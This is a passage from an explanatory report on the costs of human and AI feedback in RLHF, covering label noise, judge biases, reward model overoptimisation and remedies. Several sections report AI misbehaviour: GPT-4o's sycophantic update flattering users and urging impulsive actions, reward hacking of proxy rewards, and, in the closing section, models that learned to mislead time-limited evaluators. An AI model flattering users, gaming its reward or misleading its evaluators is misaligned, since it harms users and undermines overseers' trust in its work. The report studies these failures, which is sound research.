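Wu tested the effect of random labeling mistakes by flipping up to half the labels in Anthropic's dataset and training reward models with 86 million and 2 billion weights on the altered data. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on new pairs by 0.9 points. The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% flipped. The formula helps explain these results, because flipping 10% of labels at random does about as much harm as throwing away 36% of them, and a large dataset can lose a third of its labels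 without much effect. Flipping 30% does about as much harm as throwing away 84%.

The average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers shrank faster. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the gap in the smaller model, and flipping 33% halved it in the larger one. The formula predicts that flipping 25% would halve it.

To test whether this matters in use, Wu had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on clean labels. The model trained with half the labels flipped chose no better than random, even though the scores it gave its choices kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. At lower levels of error, accuracy alone would have been a poor warning. Such errors also carry over into reinforcement learning, which optimizes for high scores much more strongly than this test did.

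*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience to random labels. When a quarter of the labels were random, a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. When all of them were random, it was 53.2%, close to guessing. Accuracy fell least on judgements about safety, probably because the difference between a safe and an unsafe answer is usually clear.

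The harm from wrong labels depends heavily on which ones are wrong. Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps and, separately, the 30% with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clear ones left most of it intact, even though mislabeling a clear pair is a more serious error. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn mostly from close pairs, but this is a single result from two small models.

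People make most of their mistakes on pairs of responses that are close in quality. If errors on these pairs generally do more harm than errors on other pairs, real mistakes do more harm than the same number of randomly flipped labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds noisy labels in public datasets whatever their source and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The assumption of a single error rate is therefore probably the weakest part of the price calculation.

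Algorithms that correct for random labeling errors can fail when the errors are biased. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares flipping labels at random with flipping them according to length, so that shorter answers tend to win. Once 20% of labels were flipped by length, a method designed to handle noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO.

Random labeling mistakes can bias a reward model. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. With half flipped, the labels no longer showed which answers were preferred, and the reward model scored answers partly by length.

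### Filtering 40 million pairs

Real datasets contain accidental errors. According to Wu, UltraFeedback had a scoring bug, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Finding the bug took months and required someone to read through the data by hand.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested how much cleaning such data is worth. The team, from the company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. They cleaned the data in two stages:

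1. People checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human verdicts as examples in the prompt. The team trained a reward model on the results, looked for the kinds of pairs it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times, for about a million pairs in total.
2. Software processed the remaining millions. It kept pairs whose labels matched the reward model's judgement and sent many of the others back to the language models. A second reward model, trained only on pairs that people had verified, provided another check.

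In an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs to the starting data did not improve the reward model. Adding cleaned pairs kept improving it, and 290,000 of them were enough for a model with 8 billion weights to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

The team also reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them back to the training data, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6. This is consistent with the formula for random mistakes. A label that is wrong half the time carries no information, but one that is wrong 90% of the time is, once reversed, as informative as one that is right 90% of the time.

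In a test of one round of cleaning, filtering the labels with people raised the reward model's score by 2.3 points, while filtering with language models alone raised it by only 0.1. Language models had produced many of the public labels, so checking them with more language models may have added little new information. This could explain the apparent conflict with the Google study, in which AI and human labels worked about equally well.

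What the people had to work with also mattered. Liu and colleagues gave the same annotators three similar sets of pairs under different conditions.

| What annotators had | Gain in reward model score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI tools | 3.2 |

The 0.4-point gain could be due to chance, since the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators started. The 3.2-point gain is much too large for that. The protocol required annotators to do a web search for factual claims and a test run for code, so each label took more work. A developer who saves money by cutting the time per task may therefore lose most of the benefit of human labels.

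### HelpSteer3 and the trained assistant

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Nvidia paid three to five people to judge each pair of responses, rating the better one from "slightly better" to "much better" and explaining their choice in a sentence or two. The team kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those differed too much. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89.

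That figure is high partly because the team removed the disagreements before calculating it. The team says a large disagreement could come from carelessness or unusual taste, and the filter can't distinguish the two. The final dataset has three or more judgements per pair, or at least 121,000 in total. Under the simple model, collecting one judgement on each of 121,000 different pairs would have trained a better reward model, but this ignores the value of filtering. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches at the same cost.

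The Nvidia team also measured how reward models trained on this data affected an assistant. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with three reward models, one of which was trained on older data. RM-Bench measures how accurately a reward model picks the better answer, and Arena Hard and WildBench evaluate the assistant after training.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
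|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| Older data | 70.7 | 80.7 | 58.9 |
| HelpSteer3, English and code | 79.9 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | 82.4 | 69.8 | 55.5 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the smallest improvement in the assistant. The gains reported for Skywork-Reward-V2 are reward model scores too, so they may not carry over fully to a trained assistant.

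Length may explain part of the reversal. When both answers were short, the English reward model picked the correct one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was long, it did so only 59.8% of the time. The accuracy of the reward model for other languages fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English model therefore had the stronger bias towards long answers, yet the assistant trained with it scored highest. AI judges, which also tend to prefer long answers, grade Arena Hard and WildBench, so some of the improvement may come from a bias shared by the training and the test.

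### Biases of human and AI judges

People trust a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

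| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which actually contained the most. The researchers' judgments may not be perfect, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse a gap that large. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They also marked down answers to the wrong question more than 97% of the time, which shows they were paying attention, so stricter screening for attention would not have solved the problem.

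Factual errors also had little effect on the overall ratings given by a separate group. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings most, and more assertive responses tended to be rated higher (correlation 0.68). A reward model trained on labels like these would learn to favour a confident tone, and adding more labels would make it learn this more reliably.

AI judges have similar weaknesses. According to *Same question, different history* (2026), the best known are preferences for the first answer shown, longer answers and their own writing. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), AI systems reviewed research papers that had been rewritten to sound more or less confident. Several current models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the confident versions higher scores. With one AI reviewer, a confident version in native-sounding English outscored a hesitant version in non-native English about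 nine times as often as the reverse. Replacing people with AI judges therefore doesn't remove the bias towards confidence.

Shuffling the order of the answers, as Banerjee and colleagues did, turns position bias into random error that more labels can average out. Shuffling doesn't reduce bias toward an answer's length or tone, because those stay the same in any position. A developer can compare answers of similar length or adjust the scores for length, but a long answer is sometimes better because it covers more.

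### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

A sycophantic model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. If labellers prefer agreement, a reward model learns that preference and training strengthens it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this mathematically for a reward model trained on unlimited labels, so the result doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

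How strongly training pushes a model to agree with a user's false belief depends on how often labellers prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects it. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training fully maximises reward − β × KL divergence, it multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.2, a model that agreed with the false belief 30% of the time would end up agreeing 76% of the time. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it would agree almost always, although real training stops well short of fully maximising this objective.

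Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. On about 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user's error. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The team produced the answers by telling a model to agree with the user or correct them, which may give less natural text than a model would write without such instructions.

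The team also suspects, but has not shown, that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it. A product's users rate answers to their own prompts, and these ratings cost the company almost nothing.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

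Before the release, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI trusted the users. Their approval was weak evidence, because they were making the same kind of judgement that the new reward was based on and would have missed the same fault.

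OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It believes that these changes, together with the ratings, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The labels were free, but because of them OpenAI had to withdraw a finished model. It also committed to new sycophancy tests, an extra trial phase with volunteers, and holding back releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good. In Leike's terms, these commitments add to the development tax and the time-to-deployment tax of every later update.

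Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback that doesn't come from people. AI judges could provide it and avoid the problem of labellers who like agreement, but they also give in to pressure. When Wu pressed models to abandon a choice they had just made, the typical model gave way 91% of the time. This may matter little in practice, because an ordinary labelling system doesn't argue with its judge, unless the text being judged contains pressure.

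### Whose preferences the labels record

Even without mistakes or bias, labels record the preferences of the people who made them. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT follows the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general. More than 96% of the dataset was in English.

OpenAI split the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, to test how well the models predicted the choices of the group left out. The models were right 72.4% of the time for contractors in their training data and 69.6% of the time for the group left out. The small drop shows that the models had not merely learned individual quirks. But OpenAI had recruited all five groups in the same way and given them the same instructions, so the test shows little about how well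 InstructGPT's labels represent anyone outside that pool.

Combining preference data from different annotator pools can make a reward model less accurate. HelpSteer3 drew on more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. One company's annotators judged the English and code pairs and often gave strong verdicts, while another company's judged the other languages and gave more cautious ones. A reward model trained on all the data scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, lower than models trained on only the English data (79.9%) or only the other languages (82.4%). The Nvidia team attributes this to differences in how the two sets of labels reward length and formatting.

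Annotators' preferences also depend on their instructions. Nvidia told its code annotators to consider comments and style as well as whether the code worked. The reward model trained only on their labels then did poorly on tests in which only correctness counts. The labels were not wrong, but they reflected criteria that the tests did not measure.

Most datasets reduce each pair to a single winner, which hides such differences. Nvidia averaged the verdicts and left pairs that came out tied out of reward model training. A simple alternative is to train on the share of votes. If three of five people prefer answer A, the target in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes 0.6, and the reward model learns a small gap between the two answers' scores instead of treating A as the clear winner.

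A vote share doesn't show who disagreed. If half of users want brief answers and half want detailed ones, the average is a tie, and training on it doesn't steer the model toward either style. Hosking and colleagues suggest jury learning as a possible remedy. It predicts how individual annotators would judge an answer, and the developer decides whose predicted judgments to count, for example by requiring half the jury to be nurses when the question is about patient care.

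Choosing the jury is a value judgement that collecting more labels cannot settle. The method also requires a record of who gave each label, and enough people from each group to judge similar answers. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement therefore has to pay for some of the repeated labelling that would look wasteful if the only aim were to reduce random mistakes.

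## Reward model error and the limit on optimisation

Even labels free of mistakes and bias cover only a tiny sample of the answers a language model could write, so a reward model trained on them has to estimate scores for the rest. A shortage of feedback makes the language model worse through overoptimisation against these estimates, which also limits how far a developer can train on a given set of labels.

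Random errors in the scores reduce the gain from picking the highest-scoring answer but don't reverse it. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and each score is the true quality plus a random error with the same spread. Without the error, the best of 100 answers would be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. With the error, the top score is about 3.5 above average, but about half of that comes from the error, so the chosen answer is only about 1.8 better. Choosing from more answers would still improve the result.

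Quality falls when the reward model has learned a rule that stops working outside its training data. For example, longer answers are often better, but only up to a point. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with word count as the only reward, and measured quality with a 34-billion-parameter reward model. Quality rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps, then fell steadily while the length reward kept rising. An earlier study that trained for at most 400 steps had found that rewarding length worked well. Penalising repetition made the fall smaller, and adding a reward for relevance to the question largely prevented it.

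### The gold-model experiment

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a large reward model, the 6-billion-weight one from the InstructGPT project, as the truth and called them the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-weight language model against each small reward model, recorded the scores from both reward models, and found that the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

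The team optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas describe the gain in gold reward:

best of n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The logarithm is natural. The coefficient a mostly determines how fast quality improves at first, and b mostly determines how much the reward model's errors reduce it later. The table uses the first formula with a = 1.

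| d | Gain if b = 0.2 | Gain if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 7.5 | −3.75 | 1.88 |
| 10 | −10 | 0 |

With b at 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls to zero by d = 5. Halving b doubles both the peak gain and the value of d at which it occurs. The better reward model therefore helps little at first, but it allows much more optimisation before quality falls.

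The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, so a d of 2.5 corresponds to about 1,400 answers per prompt and a d of 5 to about 200 billion, too many for anyone to reach the second peak by this method. Gao and colleagues worked out their reward formula using up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the results well, though the extra answers raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

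Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step and can move it much further. The second formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from a d of 2.7 to 20 and raises the gain there from 1.4 to 5. The formula is unreliable near the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite. The two methods also need very different amounts of KL divergence for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one is of little use in setting a limit for the other.

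### Reward model size and label count

The value of b fell roughly logarithmically with reward model size, so each tenfold increase in size reduced b by a similar amount. In reinforcement learning, the value of a barely changed with reward model size.

More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but a and b changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training for four passes over 2,000 labels instead of one did not change the gold reward, but one pass over 8,000 different labels, which takes the same amount of training, improved it substantially.

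The language model's size mattered less than the team had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

One of the team's sample prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the small reward model scored a sponge highest. Out of 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which the small model scored at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23. The gold model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too. Its scores show how far the small reward models depart from a larger one, and people might disagree with both.

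### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the gap between two answers once it is large enough. They tried seven values of β with each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with ones written by people.

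Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, although a simple parabola in d fitted about equally well. Many runs with a low β did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. A developer who trained on the whole dataset at such a setting would have paid for three quarters of the labels and ended up with a worse model. IPO was less prone to this problem, especially in the largest model.

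The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, and the largest overoptimised much less. In DPO the language model's own probabilities provide the reward, so a small language model is also a small reward model. This result therefore need not conflict with the finding that the language model's size matters little.

Aouad and colleagues addressed a question that the 2022 experiment had left open, which is how far to optimise with a given number of labels. Their theory puts this limit on the gain:

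σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in answer quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of labels, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the labels contain too little information for further optimisation to raise the limit. If p is 1, that happens at a K of about 9.9 for 10,000 labels and 12.2 for 100,000, so buying ten times as many labels justifies only slightly more optimisation.

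In the proof of this result, the reward model gives an average score to any answer it has no information about, so extra optimisation neither helps nor does harm. The falling curves in the earlier experiments suggest that real reward models are overconfident about unfamiliar answers. The tests of the law also didn't use reinforcement learning, so the figures of 9.9 and 12.2 don't show where to set a limit for PPO.

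### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better model

Testing a reward model with a full training run is expensive, so developers usually first measure how often it picks the better answer on a benchmark. These scores can be misleading. In Nvidia's HelpSteer3 experiment, the reward model with the highest benchmark score improved the assistant least. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reported that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

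In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to build a benchmark that predicts results better. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them new and from real users, on subjects including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts the reward model must find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The team tested 113 reward models on the benchmark and then had each choose the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to best-of-n selection.

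The benchmark score predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3, an 8-billion-weight model, with 17 of the reward models. Tulu 3 averaged 54.1 on their tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on comparable preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought Tulu 3 to roughly the DPO level, so a higher benchmark score added little beyond a moderate standard.

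Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced no improvement. They were built from a different version of Llama than Tulu 3 was. Results also suffered when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues say accuracy is necessary for good results but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a successful reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model. This takes more work, so the development tax is higher than it would be if developers could rely on the free download.

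### Accuracy and reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for these results. A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between their scores. Suppose a language model writes two answers equally often, and the reward model scores the better one 0.51 and the worse one 0.50. The ranking is correct, but each score is only 0.005 from the average, so training hardly changes the language model. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would provide a signal 80 times as strong.

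Multiplying all the scores by a constant is not a complete solution, because the reward model's scores may differ widely only for answers that the language model almost never writes. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when the rewards for the answers the language model does write have low variance, however accurate the reward model is. Since two language models write different answers, the same reward model can work well for training one and poorly for training the other.

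They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward. Five of the reward models learned from different mixtures of pairs written by the Pythia model and pairs from a public dataset. They made another by shrinking the gaps between the gold reward's scores without changing the order of the answers. The table shows five of the seven rewards they compared, all on the same scale.

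| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward with small gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with small gaps improved the Pythia model more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, even training on the gold reward itself did worse than training on one of the imperfect substitutes. Across the six rewards other than the gold reward, the gain in gold reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. The second correlation is negative partly because an accurate reward with small gaps was deliberately included,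 so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Reward model accuracy matters more in longer training runs. With an imperfect reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so a developer can tolerate more error in a short run. For the same number of labels, labelling the current model's own answers also seems better, since this raised both the variance and the accuracy on the answers that training uses.

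### A stronger KL penalty

The simplest remedy is to raise β so that the model stays closer to its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had about the same effect as stopping early. The penalty kept the model from moving as far, but the gold reward at a given divergence was no higher than without it. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

A penalty can also be too strong. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used online DPO to train Qwen models to write stories. A second Qwen model judged each pair, and a 32-billion-weight judge trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold ratings. As the penalty coefficient β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale used in chess. At the highest β the model had barely changed, so it gained little from the feedback. A lower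 β would presumably have done harm eventually, but it did not in these fairly short runs.

### Ensembles

An ensemble uses several reward models, which ideally make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested cautious ways of combining them, such as using the lowest score any model gives an answer, so that an answer scores well only if every model scores it highly. These methods removed overoptimisation in best-of-n selection. With PPO they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. Averaging the scores was less reliable and still led to overoptimisation in best-of-n selection when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

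Every network in an ensemble has to score every answer, which multiplies the computing and memory needed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by giving one network three output layers, so the large shared part runs only once per answer. This design also avoided much of the decline that occurred with a single reward model. DeepMind's method for choosing pairs uses the same design with 100 small estimators.

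An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. If they all learn from labels that favour a confident tone, they will all overrate confident answers, so even the lowest score will be too high.

### Fresh labels on current answers

As training changes the model's answers, a developer can pay for labels on the new answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If the developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward is higher by b × d × log k than with a single stage. Two stages add 0.69 times b × d, three add 1.10 and four add 1.39, so each extra stage helps less than the one before. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same across stages and that the distances add up.

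*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a small Pythia model and a 7-billion-weight gold reward model. Each round collected labels on the model's current answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero when the model moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at the same distance. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

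The best results came from training each new reward model on all the labels so far. This takes more computing as well as more labels. If each round adds the same amount of data, four rounds take ten units of training work, compared with four units when each model trains only on the newest labels. Methods that need less computing, such as averaging the reward models from different rounds, did not match these results with the smallest reward models, although some came close with larger ones.

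Restarting the language model from its fine-tuned version in every round, which discards the previous round's reinforcement learning, also worked best. Models that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. A developer who notices overoptimisation late may therefore have to repeat the training as well as buy more labels.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

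Some newer reward models write out an analysis before they give a verdict. *Think Twice* (2025) describes one with 8 billion weights that analyses the answers and then reconsiders them. It averaged 82.6% accuracy, while the best ordinary reward model in the comparison, which had 70 billion weights, averaged 78.8%. But it took 9.5 seconds per item on two high-end processors, while an ordinary reward model with 7 billion weights took 0.015 seconds. *Think Twice* argues that the delay matters less when scoring and training run at the same time, but the developer still has to pay for the processors.

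The extra accuracy also may not carry over to the trained model. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned first with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories at every size tested, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. But in training, the verdict-only judges produced the better story writer in seven of eight comparisons. The average advantage at the peak was 126 Elo points, enough to win about two thirds of comparisons on the usual scale.

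More training did not always make a reasoning judge more useful. One judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300. A benchmark would have ranked the later version higher, but the model trained with the earlier version wrote better.

The experiment doesn't establish that reasoning was the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning and came from the same family as the others, so it might have favoured the same kinds of story as the verdict-only judges. A different Qwen model compared the best stories from two of the settings and was almost evenly split, preferring those from the verdict-only setting in 42 of 80 cases. High ratings also hid a loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the model with the verdict-only judge opened with the same line.

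Using a larger judge was more promising. A 4-billion-weight writer trained by a 14-billion-weight verdict-only judge reached a rating of 1,719, close to the 1,736 reached by a writer twice as large trained by a 4-billion-weight judge. The developer needs the larger judge only during training, but has to run the larger writer for every user.

### Labels, computing or stopping early

Stopping early takes almost no computing, but the developer has to know when to stop. The reward model's score doesn't show when, because it keeps rising. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, a writer trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and finished at 501, while a writer trained by an untrained judge finished at 542. Comparing only the final models would have suggested that training the judge was a mistake.

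Finding the peak requires a separate measure of quality at several points during training. For the offline method in DeepMind's experiment, Asghari and colleagues saved a version of the model every 160 batches, about 20 versions, and kept the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. They used a simulator to judge the responses, so they needed no human labels for this step. Human judges would have had to make about 20,000 comparisons, as many as the team's new method used for training. A rougher check with 200 comparisons per version would still have required 4,000.

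The table compares some possible expenses at the label prices used earlier. It assumes a training run with a million answers to score and a price of $4 an hour for each processor.

| Expense | General annotators at $1.30 | Doctors at $75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 more labels | $13,000 | $750,000 |
| 200 comparisons for each of 20 saved versions | $5,200 | $300,000 |
| One reasoning reward model | about $21,000 | about $21,000 |
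| Three ordinary reward models | about $100 | about $100 |

The last two rows use the scoring times from *Think Twice* and leave out the cost of training the reward models. Scoring many answers at once would make both cheaper. An ensemble of ordinary reward models is cheap enough to run that it is worth trying before either of the more expensive options. For a project that relies on doctors, the reasoning model costs less than 300 of their labels, so even a small chance of improvement could justify it. For a project that uses general annotators, it costs more than 10,000 extra labels, and the evidence that labels help is stronger than the evidence for the reasoning model.

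These choices affect different parts of the alignment tax. Labels and larger reward models add to the development tax, and repeated rounds of labelling also delay release. Stopping early saves money and time but gives up some of the helpfulness or safety that better feedback could have produced. It may also reduce the performance tax on skills the model already had, as Lin and colleagues found.

Best-of-n selection avoids reinforcement learning but uses extra compute on every request to the finished product. A system that writes 16 answers and keeps one has written 15 extra. By Leike's conversion, that is a tax of 1,500%, plus the compute needed to run the reward model.

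## Costs that remain when judgement is the limit

Cheaper labels, better-chosen pairs and early stopping all depend on judges who can usually tell which answer is better. Judges may not be able to do this on harder work, such as a long legal brief or a plan for an experiment. By the formula for random mistakes, a near-even comparison takes 100 times as many labels when judges err 45% of the time as when they never err, and 2,500 times as many at 49%. At 50%, no number of labels is enough, and above 50%, extra labels make the wrong verdict look more certain.

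Training on such labels can also make a model's errors harder to find. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, 50% contain an obvious error, and 10% contain an error that the judge can't see. The judge approves correct answers and answers with hidden errors equally often. If training removes the obvious errors and keeps the ratio of correct answers to hidden errors the same, 80% of answers end up correct and 20% have hidden errors. The model is correct twice as often, but hidden errors are also twice as common, and the judge misses every remaining error. If the questions are too hard for the model to answer correctly, only hidden errors remain after training.

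### Evaluators with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. They trained one model with 7 billion weights to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

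The team used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which is roughly how the students checked them. The table shows the results for 250 questions per task, before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved |
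|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

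Low effort does not explain this. Evaluators earned up to $3 per question and $9 per program, used the full three minutes on the questions, and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF than before. The programs had become harder to read. In one example, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

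A later examination of the code weakens the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models did not receive the passage. The researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

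The critics corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. A version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that cutting long texts is common in practice and that withholding the passage imitates real evaluators, who don't have time to check long references. The critics reply that the 2024 paper never mentioned either choice. They also say they would be somewhat surprised if cut-off text explained most of the effect on programs.

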